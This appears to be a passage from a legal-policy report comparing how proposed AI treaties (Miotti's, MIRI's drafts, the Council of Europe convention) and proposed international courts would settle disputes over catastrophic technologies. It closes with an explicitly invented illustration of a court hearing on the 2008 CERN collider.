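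Nobody can accuse either of them yet, because the convention is not in force. In late October 2026 the database listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, but not China. Only the EU had ratified the convention, at a ministerial meeting in Chișinău on 15 May (Council of Europe, 2026). The convention needs five ratifications, including three from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state, so all three are still needed.

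### Miotti's cap on computing power

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a much stricter treaty, which would ban any AI system that takes more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations to develop. Floating-point operations are basic arithmetic steps a computer performs, and the number used to develop a system is a rough measure of how capable it will be.

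Under Article XII of the draft, states in a dispute are to consult each other and settle it "by negotiation or by other peaceful means of the parties' choice". The article refers to Article 33 of the UN Charter, which lists methods from mediation to arbitration and courts, but none can be used unless the accused state agrees. Miotti drew partly on the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose dispute clause uses nearly the same words but also mentions the convention's own organs and, if both sides agree, the International Court of Justice (ICJ). The AI draft leaves out both. It has no such organs because it creates no agency, and only commits states to negotiate about one in good faith, a duty similar to the one the nuclear powers have had on disarmament since 1970.

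States would also report suspected dangerous AI development to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China could each veto any action.

Inspectors could settle some disputes without a judge, for instance whether a training run used more than 10²⁴ operations. But the draft treaty also bans "human-level" AI, which it defines as AI that performs at human level on a wide variety of intellectual tasks. One government could argue in good faith that models already on sale meet this definition, and another that they do not. The draft names nobody to decide between them, although the answer would determine whether companies had to withdraw their main products.

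### MIRI's Executive Council

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, went into far more detail. It published If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* on the website of a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The draft would create an international agency to track AI chips and approve medium-sized training runs, and would ban larger ones. Article XI sets out what happens when one government suspects another:

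1. The suspicious government notifies the other one, the agency's director-general and the agency's Executive Council.
2. The other government acknowledges the notice within 36 hours and explains itself within 5 days.
3. If this does not resolve the matter, the first government can ask the council to adjudicate. The council may have the agency's staff collect documents and hold closed technical sessions.
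4. If the council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring or the surrender of AI hardware. It can also call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions", which may include military force.

The council can also order a surprise inspection, and the host country must then open the site within 24 hours.

This procedure is very fast for international law. If a government learns on 1 January of a training run starting on 1 March and complains the next day, the explanation is due on 7 January, whereas Britain's notice rule would delay an ICJ lawsuit until July. The Chemical Weapons Convention, from which MIRI adapted the procedure, allows 10 days for the explanation.

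However, the draft sets no deadline for the council's own decision. If members cannot agree on an urgent change to technical limits within 24 hours, the council must vote, but the draft has no such rule for accusations. A council that didn't want to offend a powerful member could leave a complaint unanswered.

The council would have 15 members. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would always have seats, and the treaty's members would elect the other ten for two-year terms, spread across the world's regions. Each council member would have one vote, and a simple majority would be enough to find a violation or order an inspection. With everyone present, a majority is eight votes, so the five permanent members could not decide a case alone. None of them would have a veto. The draft does not stop a member from voting on an accusation against itself.

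### The later version

MIRI's technical governance team then wrote a version called *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It keeps the 36 hours and the 5 days but reduces the council to two members, the United States and China, which can admit others later. The council decides by consensus, so it could not find either country in violation, or inspect a suspected site there, without that country's vote.

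The new version also drops the general conference in which every member state had a vote. Other governments may raise concerns, request inspections and suggest amendments, but the two council members decide, and they can amend the treaty without anyone else's approval. Medium-sized training runs anywhere would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the site, whereas in the website draft a run counted as approved if the agency did not respond within 30 days.

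Scher and colleagues justify this by the balance of power. They think no agreement can work without both countries, and that fewer decision-makers can respond faster. They have a good case. If eight smaller countries voted to take chips away from American companies, the American government would probably refuse to comply, as it did with the ICJ's judgment for Nicaragua, and it would be unlikely to sign a treaty that allowed such a vote.

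Because the United States and China would each have a veto, the draft treaty's procedure could settle a dispute between them only if both agreed. If China suspected a secret American project, it could ask for an inspection, but the United States could refuse. The draft relies on each country's intelligence services to detect violations by the other, and China would then have to act on its own evidence. The procedure would work mainly against third countries, which have no vote.

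Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a surprise inspection requested by a state goes ahead unless three-quarters of the members of the convention's council vote against it within 12 hours. No state used this power in the convention's first 25 years, perhaps because governments feared that others would demand inspections in return. MIRI's drafts instead require their council's approval for an inspection, which makes it even less likely that a powerful state would face one.

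| | Council of Europe convention | Miotti's draft | MIRI's website draft | MIRI's later version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may complain? | States that have joined | States that have joined | States that have joined | States that have joined |
| Who decides? | Whoever both sides accept | Whoever both sides accept | 15 governments, by majority | The United States and China, by consensus |
| Deadlines | None | None | 36 hours to acknowledge, 5 days to explain | 36 hours to acknowledge, 5 days to explain |
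| Does the decision bind? | Only if both sides choose a binding procedure | Only if both sides choose a binding procedure | Orders on monitoring and hardware do; calls for sanctions or force do not | Orders on monitoring and hardware do; calls for sanctions or force do not |
| What can individuals do? | Use national remedies | Report dangers, with protection | Report dangers, with protection and asylum | Report dangers, with protection and asylum |

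### A council or judges

MIRI had reasons to prefer a council to a court. Evidence that a country is secretly training a banned model would often come from spies, intercepted messages or satellites, and governments rarely show such material to judges in public. A council can meet in private and use technical staff who already know the data centres. It can also act within days, which matters if the model could be finished within weeks.

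The need for secrecy and speed does not rule out judges, though. Courts can hear classified evidence in closed session, and the ICJ took only a day to issue its order in the LaGrand case. The council's real advantage is its political weight, since the governments that decide a case would also have to enforce the decision. But those governments would also have their own interests in the outcome. A government that sells chips to the accused country, or competes with its AI companies, would vote on whether that country had broken the rules. Neither draft requires the council to give reasons or lets the losing state appeal.

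The lack of an independent judge is most serious in Article XII, on protective actions. If there is credible evidence that anyone is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the treaty, any member may sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. The action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, and the member taking it must publicly explain its purpose and when it will end. In an emergency, that member need not wait for the council's ruling. The other members promise not to retaliate against an action that meets these conditions.

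Only the council reviews each action, and only after it happens. In the later version, the United States and China could each block a finding that its own airstrike was excessive. Only members can raise concerns, so a country that never joined the treaty, or that left it, could be a target but could not complain to the council about misuse.

Scher and colleagues reply that states will defend themselves whatever a treaty says, and that explicit conditions make abuse less likely. They add that they kept the deadlines short so that governments might wait for a ruling before using force. They cite the attacks on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent for protective actions. Those attacks also show how force can follow a political finding. On 12 June the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, to declare Iran in breach of its inspection agreement.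 The board did not authorise force, but Israel began bombing the next day, and the United States joined nine days later.

The drafts also base protective actions on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". Training a model in one's own country is hard to describe as an armed attack. Members could perhaps consent to such actions among themselves, but not for outsiders, and the Charter prevails over any treaty that conflicts with it. The drafters admitted in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies that they are "not well-versed in international law". An independent court that reviewed each protective action within a few weeks would give a wrongly targeted country a place to bring its complaint, though it would not solve this legal problem.

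### People who report a violation

MIRI's drafts protect whistleblowers much better than existing law does. They cover employees, contractors, suppliers and officials who report hidden chips, banned training runs or other serious dangers, as well as their families. Confidentiality agreements could not stop them from reporting. Governments would have to protect them from dismissal, prosecution and violence, and offer them asylum. Someone who wanted to give evidence about an AI company today would have to worry about most of these risks.

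But whistleblowers could not enforce any of this themselves. A government that imprisoned an engineer for reporting a secret data centre would violate the treaty, and the council could take measures against it. Only a member state could start that procedure, so the engineer would depend on a foreign government to complain. In the later version, the complaint would also need the support of both the United States and China, which would be unlikely if one of them had made the arrest.

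Miotti's draft is vaguer. It asks each state to establish "appropriate protections" and does not say who would check them.

Other people would have duties under MIRI's treaty but few rights. Researchers who had worked on banned topics might have to give interviews to inspectors and accept monitoring of their employment. They could ask the agency whether a project was allowed. If they disagreed with its decision, or thought an inspector had mistreated them, they would have to rely on their own country's government or courts.

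### An agency with its own adjudicators

In *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (2023), Ondrej Bajgar and Jan Horenovsky suggest a specialised international agency with a body to adjudicate disputes. Its rules would start from negative human rights, which are rights not to be interfered with, such as the right not to be killed. They chose these rights partly because a binding system needs widely accepted principles.

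A separate adjudication body would ensure that the people who investigate an alleged violation don't also decide whether it happened. In MIRI's drafts, the same council approves the inspection, receives the results and determines guilt. A separate body could also interpret terms such as "human-level AI" more consistently than a council whose majority may change after each election.

The body's usefulness to someone who fears a catastrophe would depend on who could bring a claim. The law of the sea convention lets mining companies bring claims against the International Seabed Authority before a chamber of judges. If an AI treaty copied this, the claimants most eager to sue would probably be developers that the agency had refused permission. An association that thought the agency had approved a dangerous run would also need an express right to sue. Otherwise, the judges would hear mostly arguments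 for less regulation.

An agency without its own judges can still send disputes to an existing court. MIRI says its proposed council emulates the International Atomic Energy Agency's Board of Governors, which oversees nuclear inspections and has ruled on Iran's compliance. But MIRI did not copy the clause in the agency's statute that sends unsettled disputes about the statute's meaning to the ICJ, unless the parties agree on another way to settle them.

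Chinese institutions have also shown interest in formal dispute settlement. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), led by Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, treats dispute settlement at the World Trade Organization (WTO) as a lesson for AI. An AI treaty could copy the WTO's compulsory procedure, but would have to prevent any one member from disabling appeals.

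The same report mentions China's plan for a World AI Cooperation Organization. When the Chinese government presented the idea in July 2025, it spoke of joint innovation, help for developing countries and common rules, but set out no procedure for settling disputes. An organisation meant to promote cooperation could work without one, but it would be of little use to a country that feared another member's AI project.

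### Prosecuting individuals

Pearce, in *Enforcing an AI Moratorium*, recommends learning from the International Criminal Court (ICC) how to punish people who break the rules, which settling disputes between governments does not do. Companies do most AI development, whereas the agencies that monitor nuclear and chemical weapons deal mainly with governments. The ICC is the leading example of an international body that enforces rules against persons other than states.

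Pearce proposes borrowing parts of the ICC's design, but does not propose that the ICC itself try AI developers, and thinks governments would be unlikely to agree to that. One part is complementarity, the rule that the ICC takes a case only if national authorities are unwilling or unable to deal with it properly. Under this rule, a country would have the first chance to prosecute its own AI company, and an international body could step in if the country protected the company instead. Pearce also recommends the ICC's detailed rules on cooperation, because the data centre, the developers and the company responsible for an illegal training run may all be in different countries.

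Pearce worries in particular about a company that trains a banned model where the rules are weak and then profits from it elsewhere. National regulators can inspect what the company does on their own territory but not everything it does abroad, so some international oversight would be necessary. Pearce points to the EU's AI Act as a model for the penalty. Under that act, using a prohibited AI system can lead to a fine of 35 million euros.

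The ICC could not impose such a fine on a company, because it tries only people. France proposed including companies when governments negotiated the court's statute in 1998, but the others did not agree. International courts can be given power over companies, however, and in 2016 the UN-backed tribunal for Lebanon convicted a newspaper company of contempt of court. This power matters for AI because hundreds of employees may contribute to a model, and possibly none of them knows enough to be guilty alone. A court with power over the company could also order it to delete the model.

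Neither the United States nor China belongs to the ICC. The court can still try nationals of its member states for what they do abroad, which would cover a British engineer at a company in California. It can also act when part of a crime happens on a member's territory. It used this rule to investigate the expulsion of the Rohingya from Myanmar, a non-member, into Bangladesh, a member. The rule is harder to apply before a catastrophe, when nothing has happened on the territory of the countries at risk. The American government would also resist. In 2025 it imposed sanctions on the ICC's prosecutor and several of its judges over cases against Israelis and Americans.

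The crimes the court can try now do not fit the problem either. A crime against humanity requires a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. The accused must normally have meant to cause the result or known that it would follow in the ordinary course of events. A chief executive who expects a 1 percent chance of disaster and hopes to avoid it does not meet that standard, even if the disaster happens. MIRI suggests in its annotations that governments could extend crimes against humanity to people who deliberately try to build superintelligence at humanity's expense, but most developers would truthfully answer that they were trying to benefit humanity.

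### Ecocide as a model for a new crime

In September 2024 Vanuatu, Fiji and Samoa proposed adding ecocide to the ICC's statute. Their text, which a panel of lawyers wrote in 2021, covers "unlawful or wanton acts" by someone who knows the acts carry a "substantial likelihood" of severe and either widespread or long-term environmental damage. A prosecutor would have to prove that the danger existed and that the accused knew about it, but would not have to prove that the damage occurred. This is much closer to what a law against reckless AI development would need.

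A crime for AI could keep this structure and replace environmental damage with mass loss of life. Two parts of the definition would cause difficulty. The first is "substantial likelihood", because a 1 percent chance might not qualify, although it would be an enormous risk if everyone's life were at stake. The drafters could solve this by letting the required probability fall as the possible harm grows, as Germany's Constitutional Court did in the collider case. The second is "wanton", which describes an act that recklessly disregards damage that would be clearly excessive compared with the expected social and economic benefits. Judges would therefore have to weigh a possible catastrophe against possible cures for diseases, and they could convict only if they were sure beyond reasonable doubt.

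Prosecutors would have an easier case under the word "unlawful" if a treaty or national law had already banned training runs above a certain size. They could show that the run exceeded the limit without having to argue about its benefits. They would still have to prove that the accused knew of the danger.

That requirement could lead employees to stop writing down estimates of the risk, and companies to stop asking for them, because a leaked memo containing such an estimate would be the best evidence of knowledge. The law could reduce this problem by protecting people who report a danger promptly and by making it a separate offence not to assess the risk at all.

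The ecocide proposal needs the votes of two-thirds of the ICC's member states, which had not adopted it by the end of 2025. A new crime would not apply to nationals of a member state that rejected the amendment, or to acts on its territory. Britain, France and Canada could therefore remain in the ICC and, by rejecting an amendment that created an AI crime, prevent the court from prosecuting their AI companies' staff for it.

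Governments can punish illegal AI development in their own courts without waiting for the ICC. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member to make violations a crime under its own law, including violations by its citizens abroad, and leaves the trials to national courts. MIRI's drafts similarly require every member to penalise banned research. National prosecution works only where a government is willing to prosecute its own researchers, and it would be least willing if it had secretly asked them to do the work.

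## Proposals for a specialised international court

Lawyers and campaigners have proposed new courts for global dangers since the early 1990s. They have written detailed designs for courts on the environment, climate change and human rights, and suggested ways to widen access to the International Court of Justice (ICJ). Governments have created none of the new courts. But companies or members of the public can already bring cases to a chamber for deep-sea mining, a committee on environmental rights and some arbitral tribunals.

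### An International Court for the Environment

The International Court of the Environment Foundation presented a draft statute for such a court at the 1992 UN environment conference in Rio. *Do We Need a World Climate Court?* (Keller, Gurash and Heri, 2025) describes how the foundation turned it into a draft treaty in 1999 and lobbied governments, but failed to win their support. One reason was that the court would have decided disputes over any environmental damage, a broad task made harder to define because lawyers disagree about what makes a dispute environmental. The MOX plant dispute, for example, concerned pollution, terrorism and commercial secrets. Governments accept compulsory jurisdiction more readily when a court has a narrow task, such as enforcing one treaty.

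A British group, the ICE Coalition, took up the idea in 2008. Its chairman, Stephen Hockman, thought the court would be especially valuable to campaigners in countries with weak legal systems, according to Dialogue Earth's *Protecting the planet needs a new international court*.

Riches and Bruce (2013), in *Building an International Court for the Environment*, set out two versions for the coalition. The first is an arbitral tribunal that states, companies, associations and individuals could use if both sides agreed. It could start work quickly because it would not need a treaty. The second is a permanent court. A state that joined its treaty would accept the court's jurisdiction over its own acts and those of companies, organisations and people based there.

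The permanent court would let a claimant sue the company that runs a dangerous project, which the ICJ and the human rights courts do not allow. Anyone could bring a claim, technical panels would assist the judges in most cases, and the court could issue injunctions before its judgment.

Riches and Bruce suggest limiting the court to the "most serious" breaches so that it is not overrun. Their example is the Exxon Valdez oil spill, which had already happened. A claim about an experiment that has not yet started would pass this threshold only if the judges counted possible harm as well as actual harm. Biopolitics International Organisation's *International Court for the Environment* (June 2000) was clearer on this point, because it also demanded access for the "potentially injured victim".

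According to IBA's *Time for an International Court for the Environment*, the International Bar Association supported such a court in 2014 but expected it to be a "longer-term goal". A year later, a negotiating text for the Paris Agreement listed an International Climate Justice Tribunal as an option. Governments instead chose an expert committee that cannot impose penalties. The committee took up its first two cases in 2023, against the Holy See for not submitting a climate plan and against Iceland for not submitting a report.

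### A World Climate Court

Keller and colleagues propose a court for climate change alone. They present it partly as a thought experiment that provides a standard for judging existing courts. The court could decide cases about harm that climate change causes or is likely to cause, and it would apply any relevant international law.

States and individuals could sue in the court. An association that met set criteria or obtained accreditation beforehand could combine many people's claims in one case. An ombudsperson could sue for future generations. The judges would be specialists in environmental law, human rights and general international law. They would work with climate scientists throughout, including authors of IPCC reports, which should also help the judges decide cases faster.

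Vinita Banthia earlier proposed a narrower court that would only apply the Paris Agreement. She thought states might accept it because it would hold each country to the targets it had set for itself. Keller and colleagues answer that a court unable to question those targets would do less than the human rights courts already can. They admit that states might not join their own proposed court because its powers would be broad.

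This design would be hard to copy for dangerous technologies in general. Climate judges could rely on one large body of research that governments have approved, while a court that dealt with AI, engineered viruses and particle physics would need different experts for each field.

### A human rights court that companies could join

In 2010 the human rights lawyers Julia Kozma, Manfred Nowak and Martin Scheinin published a draft statute for a World Court of Human Rights. The court would apply the human rights treaties that a state has already ratified, and its judgments would bind the parties. Companies and international organisations could also accept its jurisdiction by declaration.

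Under such a statute, CERN could have agreed to answer complaints about its collider. An AI company could do the same, perhaps to gain public trust. But the most reckless developers would be the least likely to volunteer. Governments could partly solve this by requiring developers to accept the court's jurisdiction before they can get an operating licence or sell a product in the country.

The draft would not help most people who fear a global catastrophe, because it still requires applicants to be victims and to exhaust domestic remedies first. Governments never began negotiating it. Philip Alston, an Australian human rights lawyer, argued in 2014 that such a court would be a mistake because it would concentrate too much power in one body and take money and attention from more urgent work.

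### Changes to the ICJ

The US State Department studied in 1976 whether to open the ICJ to parties other than states, including companies and individuals, and in 1997 Guatemala proposed admitting disputes between states and intergovernmental organisations. Neither initiative led to a change. To admit such parties, governments would have to amend the Court's Statute, and two-thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, would have to ratify the amendment.

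The International Court of Justice has admitted non-state participants without an amendment to its Statute, though not as parties. It let Palestine, then a UN observer, take part in the proceedings for a 2004 advisory opinion, and later heard the people who had declared Kosovo's independence. The Court could likewise invite an AI company or a scientific body to provide information for an advisory opinion, though some governments would probably object.

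The boldest proposal, from the law professor Makane Moïse Mbengue, is to treat every state as having accepted the Court's jurisdiction unless it opts out. This would bring in governments that have never made a declaration because they saw no reason to. It would hardly affect the United States, China or Russia, which would opt out.

A much smaller reform could save time by making defendants challenge the Court's jurisdiction earlier. A defendant state can now wait until the claimant has filed its full written argument, usually nine to twelve months after the case begins, and then has another three months to object. By September 2022, defendants had raised such objections in 50 of the Court's 140 contentious cases. If the three months started with the application, the average case with such an objection would be about a year shorter. The judges could make this change themselves by amending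 the Court's rules.

| | Environment court (permanent version) | World Climate Court | World Court of Human Rights | Reformed ICJ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject matter | Serious breaches of environmental law | Actual or likely harm from climate change | Rights in existing treaties | Any dispute under international law |
| Claimants | Anyone | States, individuals, associations, an ombudsperson | Victims, including groups and organisations | States; in some proposals also organisations, companies and individuals |
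| Defendants | Member states, and companies, organisations and people based there | States | Member states; companies and organisations that accept the court | States; in some proposals also organisations |
| Scientific expertise | Technical panels in most cases | Standing cooperation with climate scientists | General human rights judges | Experts if the Court appoints them |
| Emergency powers | Injunctions | Specialised judges, meant to decide faster | Interim measures | Provisional measures |
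| How it gets jurisdiction | States join the treaty | States join the treaty | States join the treaty; companies make a declaration | Automatically, unless a state opts out (Mbengue) |

None of these four designs is specifically for catastrophic risk. A treaty could define a court's jurisdiction by the scale of the possible harm, for example by covering activities that could kill more than a million people. That would include technologies nobody has invented yet, but governments could not know in advance what they were agreeing to, which is the problem that defeated the environment court in the 1990s.

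### The Seabed Disputes Chamber

Mining companies can already sue the International Seabed Authority before the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the law of the sea tribunal. ITLOS's *Contentious Proceedings Before the Seabed Disputes Chamber* sets out who has access:

- states that have joined the convention, against each other or the Authority
- the Authority, against a state or a contractor
- companies and individuals with a mining contract and a state that sponsors them
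- applicants for a contract, if the Authority refuses them or a legal issue arises in the negotiations

Every state that joins the convention accepts this jurisdiction and cannot opt out. Member states must enforce the chamber's decisions as they would those of their own highest court, a much stronger guarantee of enforcement than ICJ judgments have. But the chamber may not replace the Authority's discretion with its own or declare the Authority's regulations invalid. Contract disputes can also go to commercial arbitration, though the arbitrators must refer any question about the convention's seabed rules to the chamber.

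Environmental groups, fishing communities and others without a mining interest cannot sue in the Seabed Disputes Chamber. In 2010, when the chamber was preparing its only advisory opinion so far, it refused a request from Greenpeace and the WWF to take part.

For almost thirty years, nobody brought a contentious case to the chamber. On 5 June 2026, two subsidiaries of The Metals Company, a Canadian mining firm, sued the Authority. The chamber's president noted at the hearing that these were its first contentious cases and the first brought by anyone other than a state (ITLOS, 2026).

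The parent company had applied to the US government for permission to mine in international waters, outside the Authority's system. EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) explains that the Authority's council then requested an inquiry into whether contractors were complying with their obligations. One subsidiary, Nauru Ocean Resources (NORI), complained that the Authority would not explain the basis of the inquiry or how it would work, and asked the judges to suspend it. According to Terra Daily's *Deep-sea mining firm TMC sues international regulator*, NORI also wanted to stop the Authority from cancelling its exploration contract, which was due for renewal in July.

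The chamber acted quickly. On 29 June its president told both sides not to do anything that might undermine a later order, and the Authority's lawyer advised its technical commission to stop considering the contract extension. The judges held hearings on 2 and 3 July and issued provisional measures on 18 July, 43 days after the filing.

In ITLOS's *Case Concerning an Inquiry by the International Seabed Authority* (2026), the judges unanimously told the Authority to follow due process and explain its procedures and questions to NORI, but they did not suspend the inquiry. They also found that losing the chance to take part effectively in a decision is ordinarily an irreparable harm.

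This finding could help people who fear a dangerous project. If a treaty gave them a right to be heard before a government approved the project, they could obtain an urgent order by showing that the government was about to decide without hearing them. They would not have to prove that an accident was imminent.

So far, however, only the industry has benefited. PINA's *Naoero backs fair seabed governance as ISA extends NORI exploration contract* (2026) reports that the Authority extended NORI's contract later in July. In *Can a Private Company Litigate the Common Heritage of Mankind?*, Rozas Porras (2026) points out that the seabed legally belongs to humankind, including future generations, but that nobody can plead on their behalf. He accepts that mining companies deserve a fair procedure, but worries that repeated lawsuits could gradually turn a public regulator into a business partner with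 obligations to its customers. A court for AI with the same access rules would also favour industry.

### The Aarhus committee

The Aarhus Convention gives people in its member countries, which are mostly in Europe and Central Asia, rights to get environmental information, take part in decisions and go to court. Since 2003, any member of the public has been able to complain to its compliance committee that a government is violating these rights. Complainants do not have to be victims or live in the country concerned. The committee considers whether they could have used national courts, but it can proceed when a remedy would take unreasonably long or clearly would not work.

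In 2013 Sylvia Kotting-Uhl, a member of the German parliament, complained to the Aarhus Convention's compliance committee that people in Germany had not had a chance to comment on Hinkley Point C, a nuclear power station that Britain had approved in Somerset. The committee agreed in 2017, reasoning that a nuclear accident can affect people far beyond the border. It found that Britain had not given the German public a reasonable opportunity to learn about the approval procedure.

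The neighbours of the Swiss reactors lost at the European Court of Human Rights because they could not prove that they were in imminent danger, even though they lived only a few kilometres away. Kotting-Uhl, who lived hundreds of kilometres from the plant in her case, won without having to prove such a danger, but she was asking for much less. The committee that heard her case could not assess whether the plant was safe, and construction continued.

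The committee received about 200 complaints from the public in its first two decades, mostly from environmental groups and individuals, and only a handful from governments. Some led to changes in the law. In 2013, after the committee found that environmental lawsuits in Britain were too expensive, England capped the costs that a losing claimant normally has to pay the other side, at £5,000 for individuals and £10,000 for organisations. In 2021, after another of the committee's findings, the EU gave environmental groups more opportunities to challenge its decisions.

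The committee's findings do not formally bind governments, but the member states usually endorse them. The strongest sanction the member states can impose is to suspend a country's rights under the convention. They decided to suspend Belarus's rights in 2021, after it closed down an environmental organisation that campaigned against nuclear power, and Belarus left the convention the following year.

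### Arbitration between states, companies and individuals

The Permanent Court of Arbitration adopted special rules for environmental disputes in 2001 and for disputes over outer space in 2011. States, international organisations, companies, associations and individuals can use them, and the Court keeps lists of arbitrators and scientific experts with relevant knowledge. Under the environmental rules, arbitrators can order interim measures to prevent serious environmental harm. *Enhanced Implementation of International Environmental Treaties by Judiciary* (Rest, 2004) presented the Court as a way for individuals and associations to enforce environmental law.

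In practice, little can be enforced through arbitration because both sides have to agree to it. A company may accept arbitration in a contract with its customer, but it has no contract with the people whom an accident might harm. Many arbitrations are confidential, so outsiders cannot count the cases reliably. Few cases under the environmental rules are known, and several of those were about contracts for carbon credits. The best-known arbitration over a space project, which investors brought against India after it cancelled a satellite contract, used other rules.

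A government could make these rules much more useful by requiring developers, as a condition of their licence, to agree to arbitrate with anyone who raises a serious safety concern. Developers would then have consented before knowing who would sue, as states do under the optional clause.

### Countries that stay out

The strongest objection to a new court is that the countries with the most dangerous projects will not join it. The United States has never joined the law of the sea convention. The Metals Company expected an American decision on its seabed mining permit by mid-December 2026, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). A company that dislikes an international regulator can therefore seek a permit from a government outside the system, and a strict court would give it another reason to do so.

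A powerful country may also attack a court it has not joined. In July 2026 the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, announced a campaign to "dismantle" the International Criminal Court, with more sanctions and pressure on member states to leave (Human Rights Watch's *Rights Groups Sue Trump Administration Over Targeting ICC* (2026)).

Keller and colleagues reply that governments created that court despite American opposition. This shows that a court can exist without the United States, but not that it could stop an American company.

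*The plume carries no flag* (Mathlouthi, 2026) offers a partial answer for seabed mining. It argues that customary law obliges the United States to prevent pollution and assess environmental impacts, even though the country has not joined the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. The International Seabed Authority's council could ask the Seabed Disputes Chamber to confirm this in an advisory opinion, without American consent.

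Members of a new court could put more pressure on a company if they controlled something it needed. For example, they could bar it from selling in their markets until it accepted the court's jurisdiction. This could work against an AI company with customers in many countries, but other countries might retaliate, and exporting countries could challenge the restriction at the World Trade Organization.

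### Overlapping courts

Critics also fear fragmentation, meaning that more courts would produce conflicting judgments and let claimants choose the most favourable court. Keller and colleagues consider this fear exaggerated. They think several courts working on similar questions can develop the law in more detail, and suggest that a climate court and other courts ask each other for advisory opinions.

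For someone who fears a catastrophe, a long delay in finding out which court can decide the case is probably a bigger problem than conflicting judgments. Ireland spent years in the MOX plant dispute without learning which court could decide its whole case, and the plant kept running. A new treaty should therefore specify which court takes priority, and let the first court that receives a claim issue urgent orders until the right one takes over. EU members would need a special arrangement, because the rule on which Ireland lost still binds them.

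### Cost and weak claims

A court with open access could attract thousands of claims. The European Court of Human Rights had about 640 registry staff and a backlog of 65,000 cases in 2021. The Aarhus committee, which did not require victim status, received only about ten complaints from the public a year. Its record suggests that open access need not lead to an unmanageable number of claims, but the committee cannot stop a project or award compensation. A court that could do either would attract more people, including competitors who wanted to delay a rival.

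A screening panel could deal with most weak claims. It could apply the test from the collider case, in which Germany's Federal Constitutional Court asked whether the claimant had explained coherently how the harm could happen. It could also ask whether the claim addresses the main evidence against it. The panel should not ask how likely the disaster is, because that would bring back the circular rule of the Swiss reactor cases. Accreditation for associations would also reduce the number of claims, but the court should not require it of every claimant, because the first person to notice a danger may be an engineer who belongs to no organisation.

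The cost depends mainly on whether the court is permanent. Riches and Bruce calculated in 2013 that arbitrators charged around £300 to £500 an hour. If three arbitrators each spent 500 hours on a case (an invented figure) at £400 an hour, their fees would total £600,000, and the parties would also have to pay their own lawyers and experts. A company could afford this, but most citizens could not. A permanent court costs much more overall (the International Criminal Court's budget is nearly €200 million a year), but its member states pay for the judges.

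A public advocate would help claimants who cannot afford to bring a case. The advocate could investigate warnings, hire experts and bring claims for people without victim status, including future generations. Hungary created a similar national office in 2008 but reduced it to a deputy ombudsman's post in 2012, so an international advocate would need a budget and term of office that governments could not easily cut.

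Stephen Humphreys, a legal scholar, objects that a focus on future generations distracts from injustice among people alive today, whose rights are reason enough to act. His objection is reasonable in climate cases and also applies to most technologies discussed here, because they threaten living people first. The advocate would be most useful for representing living people who fail the victim test because everyone is in equal danger.

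### Judges and disputed science

In the dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills, Judges Al-Khasawneh and Simma complained in 2010 that the ICJ had assessed the scientific evidence badly and should have appointed its own experts. A specialised court could have permanent scientific assessors, who would sit with the judges and question the parties' experts but have no vote. The ICJ's Statute already allows assessors, and the law of the sea convention has a similar provision, but judges have hardly used either.

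Assessors from the developer's own field could be biased too. The court could reduce this bias by choosing some assessors by lot from neighbouring disciplines and publishing their reports. Like the trade panel on modified crops, it could also ask them narrower questions, such as whether a safety report overlooked a known mechanism.

Judges would still have to decide what to do when the assessors disagree. An interim order can give them time, but its strictness should depend on what the developer would lose by waiting. A two-month delay would do the developer little harm if the machine is still under construction, but a company could lose its lead over competitors if it is about to start a training run.

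### An illustration: the collider in 2008

The following invented case assumes that the permanent environment court already existed in 2008, with a screening panel, a public advocate and scientific assessors, and that CERN and its host states had accepted its jurisdiction. The claimants file on 26 August, the day the real applicants filed in Strasbourg and fifteen days before the Large Hadron Collider is due to start.

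| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 26 August 2008 | The claimants ask the court to stop the collider |
| 29 August | The screening panel rejects the argument about neutron stars, because it ignores white dwarfs, but admits a physicist's recent paper on dangerous black holes |
| 1 September | The public advocate takes over the claim and hires two physicists |
| 5 September | CERN answers at an urgent hearing |
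| 8 September | The court lets CERN circulate beams but limits collisions to energies that an American collider already uses |
| 8 December | Three assessors, including two astrophysicists, report on whether existing stars rule out the danger |
| 30 January 2009 | The court gives its judgment |

The court would probably have dismissed the claim, because the critics had no good answer to the argument from white dwarfs. But scientists whom CERN had not chosen would have checked that argument before the collider reached new energies. The interim order would not have delayed CERN's work, because the collider broke down that September.

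If the assessors had found a serious mistake, the limit would have stayed in place until CERN corrected it.

The sketch's least realistic assumption is that CERN had accepted the court's jurisdiction. Its member states would have had to give up part of its immunity years earlier, when the collider was still a plan and few people outside physics had heard of it.
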